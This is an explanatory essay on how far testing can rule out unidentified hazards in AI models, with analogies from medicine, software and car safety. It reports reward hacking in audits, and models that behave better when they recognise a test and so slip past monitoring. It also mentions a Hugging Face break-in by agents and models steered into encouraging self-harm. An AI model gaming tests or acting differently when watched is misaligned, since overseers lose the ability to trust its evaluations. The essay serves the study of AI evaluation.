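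AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model it tests has a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-positive rate. This matters because the honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have. Llama 3.3 also already had quirks before the training. An auditor that reported one of these might have found a real and unexpected fault, but AuditBench would still count the guess as wrong.

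Kane and colleagues also tried their finetuning method on seven smaller AuditBench models and could distinguish all of them from the original model. The examples they used were related to the planted behaviours but didn't match them. For example, for a model trained to be sceptical of AI laws, they used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. This suggests that testers don't have to describe a hazard exactly. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they don't yet know how close the examples need to be to the planted behaviour.

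### Changing what the auditor knows

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether Petri's results depend on the information its auditor receives. They looked at three behaviours in coding tasks, including reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

In some audits they gave the auditor a real codebase, the collection of files that makes up a program, to use as inspiration. In others they gave it transcripts of the tested model attempting a related benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10, and nearly every average for reward hacking comes from 20 audits:

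| Auditor | Model tested | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Even with the same auditor, Grok 4.5 could look almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it. The choice of auditor also affected the result. Lim and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem when different cell lines reacted differently to the same pyrogen.

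The transcripts mattered less than expected. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract, which describes the benchmark and the kind of cheating it tests for, the scores rose almost as much as with the transcripts. The auditor apparently found more reward hacking mainly because it had a better description of what to look for. This is a problem for open-ended testing, since nobody can provide such a description for an unidentified hazard.

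Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the transcripts made no clear difference when Slater and colleagues used another study's description of reward hacking. The judges agreed only moderately, and no humans scored the audits as a check.

It is also unclear which scores are closest to the truth. The codebase made the scenarios more realistic in the two pairs where it lowered the scores most. Perhaps models cheat less in realistic work, in which case the lower scores are more accurate. Or the codebase may have restricted the auditor to scenarios that revealed less of the cheating. Slater and colleagues couldn't settle this because nobody knows the true rate of reward hacking in the ordinary models they tested.

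### Hazards that somebody thought of

Planted behaviours solve that problem because the researchers know the right answer. But researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and an auditor that finds those may still miss one that nobody has imagined. Similarly, the cell tests that detected all 16 planted viruses could miss circovirus.

The way researchers plant a behaviour may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural fault might be more spread out. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that uses this by isolating the main direction in which the training changed the model's weights. The method might work much less well on a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training.

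Researchers can reply that the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. An auditor that discovers a model's devotion to inanimate objects without a hint must have searched well, because that behaviour is unlikely to be on any list of concerns. If it also finds many unrelated behaviours, planted in different ways, its success probably comes from its search method rather than familiarity with one kind of fault. This is a good reply, and it is why AuditBench's varied set of models is more useful than a larger set of similar ones would be.

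But the auditors knew that there was something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, which makes it harder to decide when to stop. The auditors may also have ideas in common with the people who chose the behaviours. In AuditBench the overlap is unusually direct, because a Claude model wrote the conversations that demonstrated each behaviour, and another Claude model, which may tend to produce the same ideas, did the auditing.

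AuditBench's planted behaviours are varied, but they aren't a representative sample of the faults that arise naturally. An auditor might find 58 per cent of the planted behaviours and a much larger or smaller share of the natural faults. The difference between the easy and hard models shows how much that share could vary, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

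Faults that were discovered by accident would make a fairer test. Just as hepatitis researchers went back to frozen blood samples, AI researchers could keep old models and give them to auditors who don't know what faults were later found in them. An AI auditor would qualify if its training had ended before the discovery. Emergent misalignment would be a good test case for an auditor trained before 2025, but the GPT-4o update that flattered users would be a poor one because sycophancy was already a familiar concern. Such a test would still include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

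## How much does a clean test result prove?

Surgeons who have performed an operation 100 times without a death can conclude that its death rate is probably low, but not that it is zero. Statisticians can use a clean record like this to calculate an upper limit on the rate of harm. The limit holds only if the test would have detected the harm and later uses resemble the ones tested.

### The rule of three

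Suppose each use of a product has the same probability p of causing harm, whatever happens in the other uses. One trial is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n trials are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

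After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 harmful events. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate that high. To lower the bound to 100 events in 100 million uses, testers would need 3 million clean runs.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to series of more than 30 cases. At 30 cases the rule gives 10 per cent, close to the exact answer of 9.5.

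The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that the product is safe. To put a probability on the rate, testers also have to say how likely they thought each rate was before the test.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper bound as the actual risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an illness kills 0.5 per cent of the population, and a drug that prevents it has caused no deaths in 300 people. The upper bound is 1 per cent, so a cautious official might withhold the drug. But someone who initially considered every death rate equally likely would now expect a rate of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.33 per cent, and would give the drug.

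Adding several bounds together also makes the total overly cautious, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. If a product has three parts and each has passed 300 trials, the separate bounds of 1 per cent add up to 3 per cent. If the three rates did add up to 3 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials for every part would be only about 1 in 8,000. The combined record supports a lower limit on the total, about 1 per cent.

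### What a clean run has to show

The rule assumes that a run with no alarm was harmless. If a run causes harm with probability p, and the test detects a fraction s of harmful runs (its sensitivity), then it flags a run with probability s × p. A clean record of n runs limits that product to 3/n, so the upper bound on p is 3/(s × n). After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0375 per cent if the sensitivity is 80 per cent. If the sensitivity is 1 per cent, the bound is 3 per cent, or up to 3 million events in 100 million uses. If the sensitivity is zero, there is no bound.

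Testers can estimate s, the chance that a test detects a hazard that is present, by planting a known hazard. For an unidentified hazard they don't know s, and it may well be zero. If none of 10,000 patients has a fever in the day after an injection, testers can conclude that the injection rarely causes fever that soon, but they can't conclude anything about how often it causes cancer ten years later.

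The test runs also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real uses is of a kind the testers never tried, and the product always does harm in those uses. All 10,000 test runs could be clean, yet 100 million real uses would cause 100,000 harmful events, more than three times the supposed upper limit.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than trying a new one. Testers who collect 100 answers to each of 100 prompts have 10,000 answers. But if harm depends mainly on the prompt, they have effectively tested only 100 cases, and the upper limit on the share of harmful prompts is about 3 per cent.

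Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the exact wording of a request can matter a great deal. They had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had a chance below 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19 per cent chance with the worst rewording.

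### When the model can tell that it is a test

An AI model may behave better in a test because it can tell the test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed leading models transcripts from tests and from real use. The models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

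Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. Only about 100 of 10,000 clean runs then show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour there is about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If the model recognises every test, clean runs cannot provide a limit, however many there are.

Nobody can look up the right correction for test recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model could also behave more carefully in tests without having a secret plan, because training on artificial scenarios could make it more careful in situations that look artificial. Contaminated heparin resembled the real drug closely enough to pass one particular test, but a model that recognises tests could pass many different ones.

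### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Even a perfect test takes time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for a critical system on an airliner. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and the system is probably only one of many critical systems on board.

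Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who begins with no opinion about how often a program fails. If it has run for T hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for at least another t hours as

T / (T + t).

When t equals T, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, testers would first need a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

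An observer with good reasons to trust the program could accept a shorter test, but their confidence would then come almost entirely from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the testers have only 1,000 hours. To conclude that the program meets this requirement, they must essentially have believed that it did before the test started.

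Past success with the same development method could support such a belief, but there are usually too few earlier projects. If all of n earlier projects met the standard, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

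Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less as testing continues. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and fixing the rare ones that remain makes little difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

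Repairs can also introduce new faults, so the clean hours from before a repair don't fully count afterwards. AI developers have a similar problem when they retrain a model, because the earlier version's clean record may not apply to the new one.

One reply is that software can now run tests much faster than aircraft can fly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing possible, and note that they never set a universal numerical limit. But they think the main doubt is then whether testers can trust the simulated environment and the procedure that decides if a run has failed. Extra runs can't settle that doubt, just as repeating a capability evaluation can't rule out a danger it doesn't measure.

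### Forecasting rare behaviour

A clean answer from a chatbot doesn't show how close the model came to giving a harmful one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered each request once using its most likely words, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, 74 per cent produced at least one.

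Researchers can use these small probabilities to predict what will happen in more conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query would elicit a chosen behaviour, such as dangerous instructions about a particular chemical. They used the pattern among the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

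The pattern is easiest to see by writing each probability as a negative power of ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third for the worst query in 10,000, which gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460. (The figures are invented, and the real method fits a line through ten points instead of two.)

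Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72 per cent of the time.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. If 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, by the same measure. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and result was less than 0.02. But small errors in probability can matter when a model answers billions of queries.

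In most of their experiments on dangerous instructions, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer containing a key word as a success, and correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

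The method requires somebody to name the behaviour first, and it assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. A clever attacker or a new kind of user would break that assumption. Nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of a popular chatbot either; the largest comparison covered only a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 50 was 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

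This technique, importance sampling, generally gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But ordinary sampling is imprecise when harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so the comparison can't confirm their lowest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

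An estimate can be much too low if the altered model seldom produces the kind of harm the original would. This is a particular concern for unidentified hazards, because researchers choose the alteration to bring out a known kind of harm. Researchers also need access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

Other methods approach a rare event in stages. Testers might find the longest tenth of a model's answers, create more prompts like those that produced them, keep the longest tenth of the new answers, and repeat. After three rounds, the answers they keep have a frequency of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach with as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models write excessively long or repetitive answers. But their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that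 converts random numbers into text, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

For even rarer events, the estimate may depend heavily on the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models with known true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and so estimated a rate of zero. Another avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, so a developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it to a less biased method.

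Developers may only want examples of a behaviour that they can examine and fix. Skapars and Manino adapted Bloom to revise its conversations after each attempt and steer the model's replies towards the behaviour. This raised the behaviour score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm in one small Qwen model, the average score was 100 per cent of the maximum, compared with 51 per cent for the best of eight ordinary attempts. A search like this can show that a clean sample was misleading, but it doesn't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

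### How often will something new turn up?

The methods for rare behaviour need a definition of the harm, but the Good-Turing estimate can help when nobody knows which harms are missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once in a set of cases:

chance that the next case is a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ total cases.

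To see why, we can remove each report from a collection in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. A report whose type appears only once would have been the first of its type for someone who had read all the others. The share of such reports is a good estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type.

Suppose a developer has sorted 2,000 reports of misbehaviour into types, and 30 types have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent, so about 1 or 2 of the next 100 reports should do so. The 1.5 per cent could consist of 30 undiscovered types that each account for 0.05 per cent of reports, or of a thousand much rarer ones. A single undiscovered type is an implausible explanation, because one that common would almost certainly have turned up already.

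The estimate concerns how often new types appear, not how severe they are. The next new type might be an odd spelling mistake or help with poisoning a reservoir, and the 30 existing types provide little evidence about which. The estimate also applies only to reports that arrive in the same way as the earlier ones, so it leaves out any harm that users never notice.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which means automatically sending a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. Ecologists use similar statistics to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. In Böhme's version, each input is like a caught animal, and its "species" might be the path it takes through the program's code.

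A long test run that finds no errors can still produce new paths. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of the next input revealing something new is then an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error, because a first error would itself be something new. If a million inputs have produced no errors and 20 paths that appeared only once, the estimated limit is 20 in a million.

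Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer doesn't choose its inputs purely at random. They describe the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, which may be very different from the chance that a determined attacker will.

To apply this to a chatbot, testers need to sort its answers into types. Almost every long answer is unique, so if each one counts as its own type, the estimate will always be close to 100 per cent. If the only types are "harmful" and "harmless", the estimate will soon fall almost to zero. A useful estimate needs types between these extremes, and whoever defines them has to notice when an answer doesn't fit.

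### Adding a second test

Testers who doubt a clean result can run a different test on the same product. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it misses 20 per cent of harmful items. If the misses are independent, the two tests together miss only 4 per cent of harmful items (0.2 × 0.2). If both tests miss the same items, the combined miss rate is still 20 per cent.

Two clean results are more reassuring when the tests make their mistakes independently. If a product had a 10 per cent chance of being harmful beforehand, each test misses 20 per cent of harmful products, and harmless products always pass, the chance of harm falls to about 0.4 per cent after two independent tests. It falls only to about 2.2 per cent if the second test repeats the first one's mistakes.

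Real tests usually fall between these extremes, even when different people develop them separately. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens with software that several teams write independently to guard against each other's errors. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose half of all hazards are easy to detect, and two tests each catch all of them. The other half are hard, and each test independently catches 60 per cent of them. Each test then has an overall sensitivity of 80 per cent, but both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of the hard hazards. That is 8 per cent of all hazards, twice the 4 per cent we would get by multiplying the tests' overall miss rates (0.2 × 0.2).

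Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence from experiments on independently written programs that using several versions improves reliability to some degree, but no agreement on how much. The old donor tests for hepatitis C, ALT and anti-HBc, seem to have tended to miss the same infected donors. Given how many infected donors each caught alone, the two would together have caught about 69 per cent if their misses had been independent, but they caught roughly half.

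Testers can measure the overlap for known hazards by running both tests on the same planted examples and counting how many escape both, but the overlap may be different for an unidentified hazard. Two AI judges might catch different planted behaviours because each has its own blind spots, yet both could overlook a harm not described in either model's training data.

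## How is approval decided when no test can settle the matter?

Different tests can miss the same hazard, so adding more tests eventually does little to rule out a hazard nobody has identified. Regulators and manufacturers then control how the product is made, limit people's exposure to it, release it gradually and watch for harm afterwards. These measures can work even when the agent is unknown.

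### Treating a virus nobody had found

In the mid-1980s, makers of clotting factor for people with haemophilia began treating it with a solvent and a detergent, which together dissolve the fatty envelope that many viruses need to infect cells. Hepatitis C has such an envelope, so the treatment destroyed the virus a few years before anyone identified it. Blood banks screening donors with ALT and anti-HBc tests at the time were still missing many who were infected.

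The treatment worked because the unknown virus happened to have a fatty envelope, which manufacturers knew how to attack. Hepatitis A has no envelope, so the treatment did not inactivate it, and in the early 1990s some haemophilia patients in Italy and elsewhere in Europe caught it from treated clotting factor. Manufacturers now usually add a step that works differently, such as heating or very fine filtration. Blood banks can't use the solvent on red cells because these also have fatty membranes.

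To measure how well a step works, manufacturers add known viruses to the material and count how many survive. Suppose a batch contains a million infectious particles and each of two steps lets 1 in 10,000 through. If the steps work independently, the expected number left is 0.01. If the virus resists both steps, all one million particles get through.

AI developers can also change the production process. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to fix training tasks that reward cheating. These fixes might prevent several kinds of misbehaviour at once. But nobody has found a feature common to most harmful behaviours, comparable to the envelope that many viruses have, so it is hard to say which unknown behaviours the fixes would prevent.

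### Keeping the dose small

An ICH guideline on chemically synthesised drugs generally requires manufacturers to identify any impurity that makes up more than 0.1 per cent of the active ingredient, with a lower threshold if the daily dose is large. Manufacturers may leave smaller impurities unidentified because most chemicals do little harm in such small amounts. The guideline calls for lower limits on unusually toxic impurities, but a manufacturer can apply these only after suspecting that such an impurity is present. Limiting the amount also gives little protection against a virus, which can multiply in the patient.

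For an AI model, the equivalent is to limit what it can reach. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It isolates them in several layers and has its strongest models try to break out. Isolation can contain behaviour that nobody predicted, as long as the model can't find a way out that those attempts missed. But isolation alone isn't enough, because a model has to affect the outside world to be useful there.

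### Releasing to a few people first

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 10,000, and the harm appears within a month. If the company sells it to 10 million people at once, about 1,000 will be harmed. If it sells to 100,000 people first and waits a month, about 10 will be harmed, and the other 990 will be spared if somebody recognises the pattern in those 10 cases and has the power to withdraw the product. Waiting a month would not help if the harm took five years to appear.

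Drug trials are a staged release, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds and then thousands. Under another ICH guideline, companies should test a drug meant for years of use against a condition that isn't life-threatening on about 1,500 people before approval, including about 100 for a full year. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in any of those 1,500. Regulators who approve the drug therefore accept that they may find some of its harms only after approval.

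The history of rotavirus vaccines shows the drawbacks of both testing and waiting. RotaShield, the first licensed in the United States, went on sale in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 infants given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases to the national monitoring system, and health officials suspended vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000.

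Monitoring found the problem in less than a year, after some infants had been harmed. The makers of Rotarix and RotaTeq each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in trials to rule out a similar risk before release. American infants did not have a rotavirus vaccine again until 2006.

The delay mattered most in poor countries, where most of the roughly 500,000 deaths a year occurred. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, about 380 of every 100,000 children died. A vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would have saved about 190 children per 100,000. RotaShield would have caused about 10 cases of intussusception per 100,000, so it would have saved far more children than it killed even if every case had been fatal. But officials could make this comparison only once they knew what the harm was and roughly how often it happened.

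Reports from doctors work well for detecting harms that are rare and soon follow treatment, but badly when a product makes a common illness more common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Many users were old enough that a heart attack was no surprise, so their doctors had little reason to blame the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a later trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. Detecting an increase in a common illness takes a comparison group, which individual complaints don't provide. A chatbot that slightly worsened depression in some users would pose the same problem.

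### Unknown situations on the road

An automated car can cause a crash even when none of its parts has failed. Its camera might not distinguish a pale lorry from a bright sky, for example. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with dangers of this kind. Under the standard, engineers divide driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them:

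| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known situation | Engineers confirm this by testing | Engineers improve the system or restrict where drivers can use it |
| Unknown situation | No action needed | Engineers search for these situations and estimate the risk that remains |

Engineers can search for unknown dangerous situations by driving long distances on public roads, generating random combinations of traffic and weather in simulation, and studying the limits of each sensor. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known danger.

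They also decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and how much testing would demonstrate it. If the limit were one dangerous event per 100,000 hours, the rule of three would require about 300,000 hours of testing without one. The manufacturer can then release the car even though some dangerous situations probably remain undiscovered. It has to keep monitoring cars in use, partly because roads change. For example, engineers who tested a car before electric scooters became common might not have included scooters in the tests.

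This is one of the few standards that deal explicitly with unknown hazards. It works largely because engineers can recognise a collision or a near miss whatever caused it. A long test drive is, in effect, a proxy test. The unknown part is usually the cause rather than the harm, which is less often true of chatbots.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models by following a voluntary code. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Only its chapter on safety and security covers "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

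*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a four-step process. A developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds protections and starts again. Every developer must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, drawing on broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights.

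Several provisions could help with hazards that aren't on the list:

- **Measure 3.2** requires open-ended testing, partly to find "unexpected behaviours".
- **Measure 3.5** requires post-market monitoring. Developers might collect user feedback, pay people who find faults or watch public forums. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety protections.
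- **Measure 4.1** requires a safety margin to allow for errors such as weak elicitation or protections that users get around.
- **Measure 4.2** requires a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when the risk is no longer acceptable.

The open-ended testing is limited in scope because it is part of the analysis of each identified risk. For example, a team might look for surprises while studying cyberattacks. If it finds something unrelated, the developer can add that to the list the next time it identifies risks, but the finding has no acceptance criterion until then. The Code also tells developers to use information from monitoring and incidents when they identify risks.

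Acceptance is also decided mostly risk by risk. For each identified risk, the developer normally defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If the limit for one danger is a score of 60, and evaluators think they may have underestimated the model by 10 points, a suitable margin would make them act at 50. They can't set such a margin for a danger they have no score for.

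The developer must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. A cautious company could use this judgment to make some allowance for unidentified hazards, but the Code does not specify how large the allowance should be. CSET fairly describes the chapter as guidance on testing models against "a range of foreseeable harms".

The Code does have some headings broad enough to cover behaviour that nobody has described, since it is easier to name a kind of harm than every behaviour that could cause it. One of its examples is public mental health. A developer who took that seriously in early 2025 might have asked whether a new chatbot could harm vulnerable users' mental health, and discovered the flattery that way.

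However, a developer is exempt from giving outside evaluators the access described above for a particular risk if it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed as safe. To qualify, the new model must resemble the earlier one, score no higher on simple benchmarks and have no known difference that would raise the risk. If both models share a fault, the outside evaluators most likely to notice it might not get the access they need to find it.

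The incident rules depend less on the developer's list. A company must report a death involving its model within 10 days, and a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it. For the Hugging Face break-in, that would have been around 20 July, about nine days after the agents got in.

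According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Enforcement for new models began in August. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs, is meant to keep companies' interpretations consistent.

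Companies have also written policies to match these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both what the EU calls systemic risks and the catastrophic risks named in a US state law, mainly for models that OpenAI has released. Developers send detailed model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to manage the risk. It is therefore much easier for outsiders to see who has promised to follow the Code than how strictly the AI Office applies it to a given model.

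### Making the developer argue for safety

Some industries require a company to explain why its product is safe, not just to pass tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "safety case" for an organised, evidence-based argument that a system's dangers are acceptably small for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. A good safety case explains how the developer searched for hazards and why that search was adequate, so a reviewer can challenge the search without naming a hazard it missed.

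Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from other engineering fields but left out much of the method. Engineers in those fields begin a safety case early in a product's design and revise it until the product is retired. They first identify hazards, then record how each design decision reduces the danger. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and often concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the argument tends to be that the developer looked for a short list of dangers and didn't find them. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is considered safe because engineers made design choices that reduce the chance of failure, as well as because it hasn't failed in tests.

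The criticism is largely right, but aircraft engineers usually know which part of a design prevents which failure, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will affect behaviour. Betley and colleagues could have documented every decision they made in training GPT-4o on insecure code without foreseeing that the model would start recommending that humanity be enslaved. Starting earlier would still give developers more chances to notice such effects.

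The first real safety case for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, also worked from a list. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about writing it, describes nine pathways to harm, with a couple of pages arguing that the risk from each was low. This structure makes the reasoning easy to check one pathway at a time, but the argument does not cover any pathway missing from the list.

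A different approach is to argue from how the model learned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system trained through debate, in which AI models argue with each other and a judge rewards the better argument. The developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to a point where neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
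3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

This argument doesn't need a list of harmful behaviours, because every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but it assumes that human judgements reliably reward correct answers. The fourth claim is also difficult when a hazard is unidentified, because the developer still has to know how much damage a single mistake can do. A system that errs once in 10,000 decisions will make about 100 errors in a million decisions. That may be tolerable if each error wastes an hour of somebody's time, but not if one could disable a power grid.

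After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI proposed making arguments like these a condition of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

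卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI approves a training run. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. Runs also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

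The dissent report is probably the most useful part for unidentified hazards, since its writer doesn't have to accept the team's list. The monitoring is less useful for them because it is designed to catch known kinds of misbehaviour. The reviewers also work for the company whose training run they might stop, although the plan gives an oversight committee and auditors access to the case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express.

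By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It said these requirements were slowing its releases. That is some evidence that the reviews have consequences, though it comes from the company itself.

### Stories and insurers

A risk analyst can't give a probability to a disaster that no one has identified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more possible AI disasters and estimate their risk. One group writes detailed stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe, including what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing rare disasters, then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Officials combine the estimates, and the groups repeat the exercise as they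 learn more.

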